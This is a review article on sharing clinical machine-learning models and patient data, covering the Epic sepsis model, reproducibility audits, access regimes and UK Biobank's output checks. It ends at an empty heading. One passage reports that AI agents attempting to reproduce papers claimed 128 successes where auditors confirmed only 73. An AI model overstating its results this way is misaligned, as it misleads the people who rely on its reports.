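# Sharing clinical machine-learning models and data: reproducibility, privacy, proprietary interests and misuse

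## What is shared when a clinical model is shared, and why do people disagree about it?

A clinical machine-learning model is a computer program that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of a complication, from patterns in the records of earlier patients. Researchers, hospitals and companies build these models from health records, scans, heart tracings and genomes. Once they publish a result, other people may want the material behind it, either to check the claim or to use the model on their own patients. The makers could share anything from the patient records to a single page of accuracy figures, so two people arguing about "sharing the model" may mean different things by it.

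Sepsis prediction is a good example of this range. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss, so many hospitals run software that scans each patient's record every few minutes and raises an alert when the risk looks high. One of the most widely used models in the United States is a proprietary one from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first, which dates from 2018.

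Each step in building such a model produces something its makers could release. They first choose which patients to include (the cohort), decide what counts as sepsis and when it began, and turn untidy records into a regular table (preprocessing). Training software then adjusts a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's scores fit the known outcomes. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each item in the record by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a risk. Finally, the makers test the model on patients they kept out of the training.

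### What the makers could release

Raw records would let an outsider check nearly everything, including whether a patient marked as septic in the table really was, but that check would require reading patients' medical charts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did a check of this kind within their own health system, reviewing 35 patient records to confirm that their database queries had found the right cases.

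De-identified data are records without names or other direct identifiers, though a person may still be recognisable from what remains. For a public competition in 2019, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, posted such records for 40,336 intensive-care patients from two US hospital systems, with 40 variables for each hour of a stay. Anyone could train a sepsis model on them and compare it with other people's. But the organisers had merged repeated heart-rate readings into one median per hour, so outsiders could not test whether finer timing would have changed the predictions. Removing more detail to protect privacy further limits what outsiders can test. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, describe a choice between accepting some risk of re-identification and badly reducing the data's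 usefulness.

Cohort definitions and preprocessing code contain no patient data, and they are easy to underrate. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance).

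| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Every row used the same model and the same patients. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) reported in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that the details matter even within one definition. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret, and even harder to check, without the code used to identify which patients had sepsis.

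Training code shows how the developers produced the model's weights from the patient data. An outsider can check it for mistakes or run it on other patients' data, which yields a different model. Even on the same data, running the published code may not give the same result. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, point to two causes. Software libraries silently fill in default settings that can change between versions, and results can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in training. In one study they cite, the choice of seed alone could inflate estimated performance as much as twofold. That study concerned deep reinforcement learning, and logistic regression is much less affected, but many newer clinical models are neural networks.

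Anyone with a model's weights and the software to run them can apply the model to any patients, as often as they like, without the makers' supervision. If the model is a logistic regression, they can also see how much an order for antibiotics raises the score. The weights do not show which patients the makers left out or how they labelled the rest. Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*, complains that most code posted online is only a trained model that nobody can retrain, which makes it much less useful. The competitions he leads now require the training code as well as the trained model, and the organisers rerun the training themselves.

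When a model is shared through an online interface, the maker keeps the weights, and outsiders send in a record and receive a score. Epic's customers have roughly this kind of access, since they see the scores in their own record systems. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined scores from the first version of Epic's sepsis model for 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the team also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Some of the fall may be because records contain less information early in a stay. The more likely cause is label leakage, meaning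 that the model's inputs included information that already pointed to the diagnosis, so it flagged patients whom doctors were already treating. The team could detect the weakness from the scores, but could not tell from them which inputs caused it.

If the makers publish test results only, an outsider can ask whether the figures are plausible and consistent with one another, and little else.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

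"Reproducible" can mean several things, and each requires different items from this list. McDermott and colleagues distinguished technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, though later authors mostly use the word "reproducibility".

Technical reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. For the sepsis model, an outsider would need the original patient table, the preprocessing and training code, the software versions and the random seed. Belbasis and Panagiotou (2022), in *Reproducibility of prediction models in health services research*, ask for the complete analytical environment, and note that the agreements under which researchers receive health records often forbid sharing them. With only the weights and the test patients' data, an outsider could do a partial check by recomputing the published accuracy, but could not repeat the training.

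A result has statistical reproducibility if it holds under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a different split of patients between training and testing. Checking either one requires the data and code that can be rerun. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) also counts a new sample of patients from the same population as such a change. A working copy of the model and data from next year's admissions at the same hospital would be enough to check that.

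A claim is conceptually reproducible if it holds under conditions that differ from the original ones but still fit its description, such as at a hospital in another city with different patients and record-keeping habits. The tester needs the model, or a description full enough to rebuild it, along with the definition of the outcome and the new hospital's records, but not the original patients' records. Reyna and colleagues built this test into their competition by withholding all the data from a third hospital system. The entries generally did much worse there than at the two systems whose records the teams had trained on, and the worst affected were typically those that had picked up one hospital's way of collecting data.

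People disagree about how much each kind of reproducibility matters. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) argue in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* that conceptual reproducibility is sometimes neither achievable nor necessary, because a model that works for one group of patients is still worth having. They consider technical reproducibility essential because nobody can audit a claim about performance without it. They also call it virtually impossible to study how new models behave in varied clinical settings without the underlying code and data, but the history of the Epic model does not support that claim.

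### Why new patients cannot replace an audit

Beam and colleagues call a study reproducible if an independent group obtains the same result using the original data and code. They call it replicable if an independent group collects new data, repeats the analysis and reaches the same conclusion. Replication by definition requires no access to the original data or code.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's news release, gives the result as 63%, compared with the 76 to 83% Epic had reported (an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.76 to 0.83). For the second version, Wong and colleagues collected results from 227,091 encounters at four health systems, which shared no patient data with one another. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own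 0.83 to 0.86. The model was already raising alerts at those hospitals, which may have changed when doctors ordered the tests and drugs that define sepsis and so raised the AUROC. Even so, both studies are informative, and they were done without Epic releasing its training data or code.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies. If Epic had published everything, an outside researcher could probably have reproduced the 76 to 83% figure exactly, but it would still have been little help in judging whether the model caught sepsis early. Beam and colleagues point out that a reproducible study can be incorrect.

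A model may do worse on new patients because the patients differ, the disease is defined differently, the scores were read at a different time, or the developers made a mistake. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published test results for the first Epic model range from 0.47 to 0.83, but the range alone doesn't show which explanation applies. The Michigan researchers could identify the definition as the main cause only because they knew how Epic had defined its outcome. An audit of the original claim therefore needs at least the outcome definition. To rule out an error by the developers, it also needs the original data and code, or someone trustworthy who has seen them.

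### Four interests

The first interest at stake is in checking results, which matters to other researchers, regulators, hospitals about to switch a model on, and patients whose treatment may depend on an alert. Singh used the Michigan study to argue for more open-source models that hospitals can test and, if necessary, turn off.

Patients also have an interest in confidentiality, so a patient can want both the model checked and their own records kept private. Hospitals and insurers protect that confidentiality, mostly through contracts.

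Commercial value matters most visibly to companies like Epic, for which the weights and the training method are products. Academics have a similar interest in their data. Li, Mao and Wu (2022), in *Can we share models if sharing data is not an option?*, describe researchers who withhold data that took years to collect because they fear others will publish first or give them no credit. They also describe poorer countries that fear others will free ride on their data.

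Preventing misuse is not so obviously any one group's concern. Li and colleagues observe that people who download a dataset can pass it on or manipulate it without supervision from its source. The people harmed by misuse may have had no part in the release. A sepsis model is of little use to someone with bad intentions, but the same rules often have to cover genomes and much more capable models.

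These interests conflict over particular items. Publishing the cohort code doesn't harm patients but may harm a company's commercial interests, whereas releasing de-identified records from a public hospital may put patients' privacy at risk without harming a company.

### From tapes to large models

Sharing began on a small scale, which made such conflicts easier to manage. In 1975 groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital began working together on software to detect abnormal heart rhythms. They wanted a common set of recordings for comparing rival programs objectively, according to PhysioNet, the archive that grew out of the work. The resulting MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database of 1980 contains 48 half-hour heart recordings, with a label on each of about 109,000 beats. According to Clifford, the team sent it on magnetic tape to about 100 sites, and it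 became a standard in the US approval of rhythm-analysis systems. A CD-ROM edition followed in 1989. The American Heart Association built a comparable database at about the same time but never made it public, and Clifford judges that it has not had the same influence.

PhysioNet went online in 1999 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, and 25 of the complete recordings became free to download that September. By June 2025 it held more than 15 terabytes in 215 open databases. Over 150 others, which together held much more data, were open only to credentialed users, who had proved their identity, completed training and signed an agreement on use. The newest collection of heart tracings has over 10 million recordings, too many for experts to label by hand. Developers use collections of this size to train foundation models, which are large models meant to serve many tasks after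 a little further training. Clifford worries that even free data are of little use to groups that cannot pay for the computing.

### Sharing the model in place of the data

When patient records are too sensitive to release, researchers and hospitals may be able to exchange models instead, which Li and colleagues call the model-sharing strategy. An outside researcher asks a hospital for access and receives only a list of the variables in its data and the number of patients. The researcher then sends the hospital an untrained model. The hospital trains it on its own computers and returns the trained model or its outputs, and they repeat the exchange until the model is good enough. In federated learning, one form of this strategy, several hospitals train copies of the same model and a central server merges their weights. A sepsis model, for example, could be trained on records from all the hospitals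 without any record leaving the hospital that holds it.

The proposal would help protect confidentiality and the data owners' claim to credit, but it does less to help others check the work. Li and colleagues concede that hiding the data also hides their biases, which pass into the model, where users can hardly trace them. Researchers can test a returned model on new patients, but the model alone is not enough for technical reproducibility.

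The privacy case rests on Li and colleagues' claim that it is "infeasible to infer the raw data from the models". A few pages later, they acknowledge that attacks on a trained model can leak private information, and they recommend further protections. The claim is easy to believe for a logistic regression with a few dozen weights, but a large neural network can retain details of individual patients, and its weights cannot be withdrawn once they are public. The proposal therefore depends on whether a trained model is less sensitive than the records used to train it, and by how much.

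## How often are clinical models shared, and can their results be reproduced?

Most published clinical models come without the data and code that an outsider would need to rerun them, and even someone who has both may not get the same result. Several teams have counted how often researchers share data and code, but far fewer have tried to run what was shared, so there is less evidence on how much of it works.

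### How often researchers share data and code

In *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (2021), McDermott, Wang and colleagues reviewed 511 papers presented at machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2019. About 55% of the health papers used a public dataset, compared with more than 90% in both computer vision and natural language processing. About 21% of the health papers released code, compared with 39% in computer vision and 48% in natural language processing. Privacy can explain why fewer health papers used public data, but not why fewer released code. Only 23% of the health papers tested their claims on more than one dataset, compared with 80% in computer vision. Health papers did better than those in the other fields at reporting how much their results varied between runs, which 44% did.

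Wu and colleagues studied a later and larger set of papers with a cruder method. They gathered 2,610 papers from 2018 to 2024, 528 from three conferences on machine learning for health and 2,082 from PubMed, the main index of medical literature. A program searched each paper for the names of well-known public datasets and for links to code-hosting sites such as GitHub. By this count, 74% of the papers relied on private data or did not share code.

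About 60 to 70% of the conference papers used public data, but only 25% of the PubMed papers did. Code sharing rose over time at the conferences but stayed below 20% in PubMed. Topics differed less than venues. Papers on biosignals, such as heart and brain recordings, used public data most often. Genomics and other biomedical papers shared code slightly more than the rest, and papers on electronic health records shared it least. Papers written entirely by industry authors mentioned public datasets more often than academic papers did, perhaps because Wu and colleagues classed research hospitals, which have their own private records, as academic.

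To test the search, the team read 30 of the papers by hand. The program had found public data in 10 (33%), but 15 (50%) used it. For code, the program and the readers each counted seven papers (23%), but two of the seven were different.

This error weakens the claim that private data dominate the field. Wu and colleagues estimate that private datasets account for 65 to 75% of all use, but if the program missed public data at the same rate throughout, the true share is nearer half. The error hardly affects the finding that 74% of papers lack public data, code or both. A paper is left out of that figure only if it has both, so if 23% of papers share code, at least 77% must lack one or the other, however many use public data. The hand check of thirty papers is too small to distinguish 74% from 77%, but it gives no reason to think 74% is too high. The figure may well be too low, because the program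 counted any link to a code site without checking what was there.

Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, examined 3,967 open-access studies that had developed, updated or tested a clinical prediction model and that cited TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for such studies, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI. They used a large language model to read the articles and checked its answers against those of two human reviewers on 500 of them. They counted 482 studies (12.2%) as sharing code but confirmed the code for only 380 (9.6%), because the other 102 had put it in an appendix or on a site that the team's software could not read. The rate is rising slowly and reached 15.8% in 2025. Authors who cite a reporting checklist probably care more than most about openness, so the rate across all prediction-model studies is probably lower.

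The language model then assessed the 380 online code repositories. These assessments were less reliable than those of the articles, especially on whether the documentation was adequate.

| Item in the repository | Share of repositories | What it gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the purpose and expected outputs | 52.1% | A way to tell whether a run has worked |
| List of required software | 37.6% | The means to set up the code |
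| Software versions | 21.6% | Protection against defaults that change between versions |
| Data or a sample dataset | 37.1% | Something to run the code on |
| Licence | 35.3% | Permission to reuse the code |
| Automated tests | 3.9% | A quick check that the code still works |
| Fixed random seed | 64.3% of the 286 that needed one | The same chance choices as the original run |

None of these three audits counted how often trained weights were available. In machine learning generally, *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that about half of papers have public code, and that repositories with model weights are less than half as common as those with training code. Weights for clinical models are probably even less available.

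### Public data without the code

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested whether studies that use a public dataset can be rebuilt from their published descriptions, without the code. They used MIMIC, a database of de-identified intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC appears in over 28% of recent papers at one of the health conferences Wu and colleagues scanned. Johnson and colleagues found 28 studies that had used it to predict which patients would die, only three of which had open code. The studies reported 38 experiments, and the team tried to rebuild the patient group for each one from the text alone.

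In 17 of the 38 experiments (45%), the rebuilt patient group was more than 25% larger or smaller than the published one. Johnson and colleagues round this to half. Seven groups matched exactly, but these matches are weak evidence of reproducibility, because four came from a ready-made set of 4,000 records issued for a competition and three were random samples of a stated size. Of the 31 groups that the team had to reconstruct, 17 (55%) were off by more than 25%. The largest discrepancy was 11,767 patients.

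The papers left out details that their authors may have thought obvious or too minor to print, such as the minimum length of stay or how to treat readmissions. Some said they included only patients in the medical intensive care unit, which could mean patients who were physically in the unit or patients under the care of its doctors. Several studies of death within a year reported rates at least 10 percentage points below the rebuilt ones, probably because they had excluded, without saying so, patients who died in hospital. One of the closest matches (10,066 patients against 10,696) was a study whose author had described its methods at length in a doctoral thesis.

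The rebuilders caused some of the mismatch themselves, by using a newer edition of MIMIC than the original studies had used and by not asking the original authors for help. Even so, the mismatch makes the published accuracy figures hard to compare. A plain logistic regression on the rebuilt patient groups equalled or beat the best published result in 64% of cases. This could mean that the more elaborate models added little, or that the rebuilt groups contained patients whose deaths were easier to predict.

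*Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, a 2025 review, describes much the same problem eight years later. It reports that many users still write their own scripts to extract patients and measurements, and that there are many incompatible ways to extract something as simple as a lactate result.

Common data formats solve part of this. The OMOP common data model, maintained by an international research network called OHDSI, arranges any hospital's records into the same tables with the same codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. The newer Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is a simpler format that stores a patient's history as a list of events, each with a time, a code and sometimes a value. Researchers can then define a patient group in a script that should run on any database in the same format, instead of in a paragraph that each reader interprets differently. McDermott and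 colleagues note that OHDSI's users have already run studies across many institutions and countries. But Wu and colleagues describe adoption of both formats as incomplete, and researchers using a shared format still have to choose which definition of sepsis to use. Hospitals also have to convert their records to the format, and this extra preprocessing step can introduce mistakes.

### Results that reproduce and are still wrong

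Some intensive-care patients in MIMIC have several stays. When Johnson and colleagues divided the records into training and test sets, they kept all of each patient's stays in the same set. Otherwise a model could have scored well on the test partly by recognising patients from its training data. When information from the test set reaches a model during training, this is called data leakage. Label leakage, a different problem in which the inputs themselves point to the diagnosis, probably inflated the scores of Epic's first sepsis model.

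Wu and colleagues cite an example from research on preterm birth. Many teams had used a public collection of recordings of the uterus's electrical activity to predict which women would deliver early, and had reported near-perfect results. Only a small minority of the women delivered early, so the teams balanced the data by adding copies or near-copies of the preterm recordings, a technique called over-sampling. In *Overly optimistic prediction results on imbalanced data*, Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) noticed that some teams had over-sampled before dividing the data, so near-copies of the same recording ended up in both the training set and the test set. Because the recordings were public, they could repeat the analyses with and without this mistake, and they found that the near-perfect results depended on it.

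Rerunning the original code on the original recordings would have reproduced the impressive figures without revealing the mistake. Someone had to read the method critically to find it, and then needed the data to prove it. Tests on new patients could not have pinpointed the mistake, which makes this case a strong argument for sharing data.

Open data can also expose faults in the data. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, a team led by Alexander Gibson of the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where anyone can post data. They found no information on when, where, why or how the records were collected, and could not establish that the datasets were authentic. The datasets underlie 125 published studies of clinical prediction models, all of which had passed peer review (QUT, 2026). Anyone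 can download the files and repeat those studies, but the results may not describe real patients. Counting studies that use public data therefore overstates how much research outsiders can usefully check.

### What happens when someone reruns the work

Among papers that have both code and data available, estimates of the proportion whose results can be reproduced range from 17% to 82%, according to *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*. Such a wide range is of little use for estimating the rate in any one field, and most studies that rerun clinical models are small.

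*Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* tried to reproduce five papers and failed with three. In the worst case, a model that diagnosed the disease from brain recordings had a reported accuracy of 98%, but the rebuilt version reached only 62%. The original team had not released its code, so the new team worked from the paper's description and may have missed a step it didn't mention. Students at a hackathon had an easier task in *A Master Class on Reproducibility* (2026). They started from the trained weights of three models that reconstruct magnetic resonance images and tried to recreate one figure from each paper without retraining the models. They managed to recreate two of the three figures.

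A more systematic count comes from drug discovery, where models predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. *Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016* covers 50 such models. Only 17 came with a licence, the weights, and code for preprocessing, training and use. Nine of those 17 reproduced the published accuracy within statistical error. Broken preprocessing code caused several of the failures, even where no files were missing. The developers of these models had no patients' privacy to protect, so clinical models are unlikely to do much better.

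AI agents are starting to make larger counts practical. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 published papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry, along with the registry's data and documentation. The agent wrote its own analysis code for each paper and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

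That is a far better result than Johnson and colleagues had with MIMIC, but the two are not directly comparable. The SEER papers mostly report how common cancers are and how long patients survive, and they do not build prediction models. A registry's records are also more uniform than those of an intensive care unit. Of the 420 claims that the agent could not reproduce, Liu and colleagues attribute 60% to problems with the data, mostly missing data, and only 11% to papers that did not fully specify the analysis. A public dataset supports technical reproducibility only as long as someone keeps the old versions. The registry dropped Detroit from its main releases in April 2022, for example, so researchers can no longer recover the exact patient groups behind some older papers.

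The agent also tried reasonable alternatives to the papers' analytical choices. It flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings because a different choice might seriously change them. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and found that nine did not hold up and the tenth needed further review.

In general machine learning, agents have had much less success. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports 400 attempts to reproduce papers. The agents claimed 128 successes but auditors confirmed only 73, so someone still has to check the agents' work. The confirmed successes came from 13 of 132 attempts (10%) on papers without released code and 60 of 268 (22%) on papers with it. Code probably helped, though the two groups of papers may also have differed in difficulty. These rates are a poor guide to how many of the papers are reproducible, because a stronger agent would probably have reproduced more. Including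 failed attempts, the average cost was $66 per confirmed reproduction. At that price, the main obstacle to checking clinical work will often be access to the data and code rather than labour.

### Does sharing bring more citations?

Many clinical researchers do not even share their code. Celi, Citi and colleagues (2019), in *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, attribute this to the effort of sharing, which outweighs the reward. Researchers worry that others will find bugs, that the code is too messy to show, or that they will have to help strangers use it.

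Wu and colleagues argue that sharing brings a larger reward than researchers think. In their data, papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. They conclude that sharing "significantly enhances the impact of the work".

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because papers with shared code or data differ from other papers in ways that also affect citations. They appear more often at specialist conferences and may come from better-funded or better-known groups. Papers that use MIMIC may be cited because later MIMIC studies need a baseline for comparison. Those citations would come from choosing a popular dataset, whether or not the authors released any code. A few very highly cited papers could also distort the average, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups overlap so much that an individual researcher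 might notice no difference.

Another problem is that citations were counted differently for PubMed and conference papers. The counts for PubMed papers came from a tool that draws on citations from other papers in PubMed, while those for conference papers came from Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, which cover far more publications. Sharing is more common among conference papers, so part of the 110% difference in citations may come from the broader coverage.

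Sharing could still raise citations somewhat, since other researchers can build on code they can run. Papers with public data had higher average citations in every year of the study, so the gap is not only due to older papers having had more time to be cited. A fair test would compare similar papers, such as those a journal published just before and just after it began to require code. Until someone runs such a test, researchers have no good reason to expect that posting a repository will double their citations.

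### Do checklists change what researchers share?

The original TRIPOD reporting checklist, which sets out what a paper should contain, had no item on code. TRIPOD+AI added item 18f, on the availability of analysis code, alongside a similar item for data. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension for studies of large language models, also covers data and code, and adds items specific to those models, such as the version used. Authors can satisfy the code and data items by stating that neither is available.

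The best evidence on behaviour comes from Sounack and colleagues, who found that among studies published in 2025, 29.7% of those citing TRIPOD+AI shared code (30 of 101), compared with 11.8% of those citing only the original TRIPOD (42 of 356). The new code-sharing item may have prompted some authors to share. But researchers who choose the AI version are also more likely to be programmers and to publish in journals that expect code, and Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may explain part of the gap. Their sample does not allow a comparable test of TRIPOD-LLM.

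Journals seem to have more influence, although this comparison is not controlled either. The four journals with the highest rates of code sharing all give authors guidance on sharing code. At *npj Digital Medicine*, where 57% of the studies shared code, editors reserve the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable. Of the 71 journals with more than ten studies in the review, 17 had no studies that shared code. However, repositories were no better at journals with higher rates of sharing.

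Celi and colleagues edited a collection of machine-learning papers for *PLOS ONE*. The journal already had a firm policy on sharing, but in their experience journals often enforced such policies weakly. For the collection, the editors required a link to the code and refused to accept intellectual property as an excuse. Under these rules, several authors who had at first offered their data "upon request" posted them in public repositories. The call for papers had announced the rules in advance, so these authors were probably more willing to share than most.

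Sounack and colleagues are developing another checklist, TRIPOD-Code, to specify what a usable repository should contain (*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline*, 2026). A good checklist could fix the missing software versions and instructions, but it cannot show that the code reproduces the published result. Celi and colleagues did not run the code they collected, and thought that running code was too much to ask of overstretched referees. The organisers of Clifford's competitions can rerun the training because they already have the data, which journal referees usually lack.

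## How is patient data shared with researchers, and do the safeguards hold?

Data holders share patient records in three main ways: posting them for anyone to download, letting vetted researchers download them under a contract, or keeping them on a controlled computer system where researchers analyse them. Tighter access makes the records harder to misuse, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to rerun a published analysis. Contracts alone have a poor record of controlling where copies go. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website were offering the health records of British volunteers, apparently taken from a system the volunteers had reason to believe was secure. It is much less clear how often anyone recognises a patient in such records.

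### Three levels of access

Anyone can download the MIT-BIH heart recordings from PhysioNet without asking permission. Open release is best for checking results, because any sceptic can get the data, and it suits data that contain little information about the person. It is also irreversible, because PhysioNet cannot recall downloaded copies.

PhysioNet uses credentialed access for MIMIC, an intensive-care database. A researcher registers under a real name, gives an affiliation and a referee, completes a course on research with human subjects, and signs a data use agreement. The agreement forbids trying to identify patients or passing the records on, even to a colleague in the same office, who has to apply separately. Approved researchers download the files to their own computers, and those who publish results must share their code. A second team can obtain the same files in the same way,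 so credentialed access still allows technical reproducibility.

PhysioNet cannot see what happens to the files after that, and online language models have made careless sharing easier. A researcher who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it. PhysioNet warned users in 2023 that its agreement forbids this, and pointed them to cloud services where they could opt out of human review of their data. It issued further rules on online models in September 2025, but it still relies on researchers to follow them.

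In a secure research environment, researchers analyze patient records on a remote system and cannot download them. To get access, they apply with a specific project, and their institution signs a contract. When they want to take out a table, a chart or a piece of code, they submit the file for output checking, and a member of staff or a program inspects it before release.

The checker looks first for rows that describe individual patients, but a table of totals can also identify someone. If it shows one person with a rare disease in a small town, a neighbour may know who that is. Hiding the 1 does not help if the reader can work it out by subtracting the other figures from the total. UK Biobank (2026), the charity that runs a health study of 500,000 British volunteers, tells researchers to round the counts they publish to the nearest five or more, suppress very small ones, and calculate totals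 from the altered figures so that nobody can work out the original numbers. Trained models can also retain details of individual patients, and they are harder to inspect than tables.

Many British data holders describe their safeguards with the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed in 2003. Emily Jefferson and Cassie Smith of Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data science, define its parts in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (2026):

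| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe people | Only trained, accredited researchers get access |
| Safe projects | The use is ethical, appropriate and of public benefit |
| Safe data | The holder removes direct identifiers and supplies no more than the project needs |
| Safe settings | Researchers work in a secure, controlled environment |
| Safe outputs | Someone checks results before release |

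The framework leaves each data holder to decide how strictly to apply each part. Jefferson and Smith report that the UK has around 100 secure environments for health data and no mandatory standards for them. Most limit what researchers can take out, and the great majority check outputs by hand, but some are more permissive. Our Future Health, another large British study, describes an output airlock and a mix of manual and automated controls in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. Genomics England's *Data security and you* warns that one researcher's deliberate breach can get the whole institution banned, and that deliberately trying to identify a participant could lead to a criminal charge.

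### De-identification under US law

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the data holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, and every date more precise than a year. The holder combines ages over 89 into a single group and may keep the first three digits of a postal code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

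Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training examines the dataset and certifies that the risk of identification by an expected recipient is very small. The rule sets no number for "very small", so the expert can keep details a study needs, such as exact dates, and reduce the risk in some other way. But two experts may disagree about the same dataset.

Safe Harbor is easier to audit, because anyone can check a record against the list, but it doesn't account for how unusual the rest of the record is. A patient with a very rare disease and an unusual operation may stand out even without any of the 18 identifiers. The method also removes some information that researchers could use. MIMIC's curators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the hours between admission and the first antibiotic but hides whether two patients were in hospital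 during the same outbreak.

Once records meet either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts what a recipient does with them. The ban on re-identifying MIMIC patients comes from PhysioNet's agreement.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has chosen secure environments as the normal way to give researchers access to patient data. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which set up the European Health Data Space, covers secondary use of health records, meaning use for research, policy or product development rather than the patient's own care. Hospitals, companies and other data holders will have to make listed categories of data available through a public body in each country, called a health data access body.

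Researchers will apply to that body for a permit and explain their purpose. Permitted purposes include scientific research and training or testing algorithms, but not marketing or decisions that harm individuals, such as raising someone's insurance premium. The body will supply anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Researchers will work in a secure processing environment and may take out only non-personal data, such as aggregate statistics. Patients can opt out, although member states may make exceptions for certain public-interest uses.

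Trade secrets do not exempt a dataset from the regulation. A company that thinks its data contain them must tell the access body, a public authority, which parts need protection. The body then chooses the safeguards, which may include a contract between the company and the researcher. It must refuse access if no safeguard would adequately address a serious risk to the secret. The regulation's list covers only data, so a developer can still keep its training code and weights private.

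The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. They will extend to genomic data and several other categories on 26 March 2031.

### Twelve years of downloads at UK Biobank

Until then, most data holders set their own rules, and UK Biobank shows how those rules can become outdated. The study recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. It holds their questionnaires, measurements, scans and genomes, and adds information from their health records as they get older. The volunteers agreed that researchers at universities or companies anywhere in the world could use the data for health research in the public interest.

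When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they at first downloaded copies of its data. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that required it to keep the data secure, not share them with anyone, and delete them when its three-year project ended. By mid-2024, tens of thousands of researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

UK Biobank first changed how it shared data because whole-genome files were too large to send out. In 2020 it set up a cloud system, the Research Analysis Platform, which opened to all researchers in September 2021. From the start, researchers could use genome sequences only on the platform. They could still download everything else until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data, with a few exemptions.

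The new block marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable, but researchers still needed to download their results, and nobody checked whether those result files contained participants' records. A researcher could copy records into a new file and download that. The rules forbade this and researchers were trained not to do it, but the company that ran the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

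UK Biobank knew that output checks were missing. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until checks were in place, but the hospital diagnoses already there remained available without checks. It estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it began planning an automated system and went out to tender in February 2026. A month later the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank was running a research environment "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

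UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but it interpreted them loosely. It listed a contract with strict security terms under "safe settings" and its own review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs", although neither would stop a file from leaving the platform.

### Data leaks through shared code

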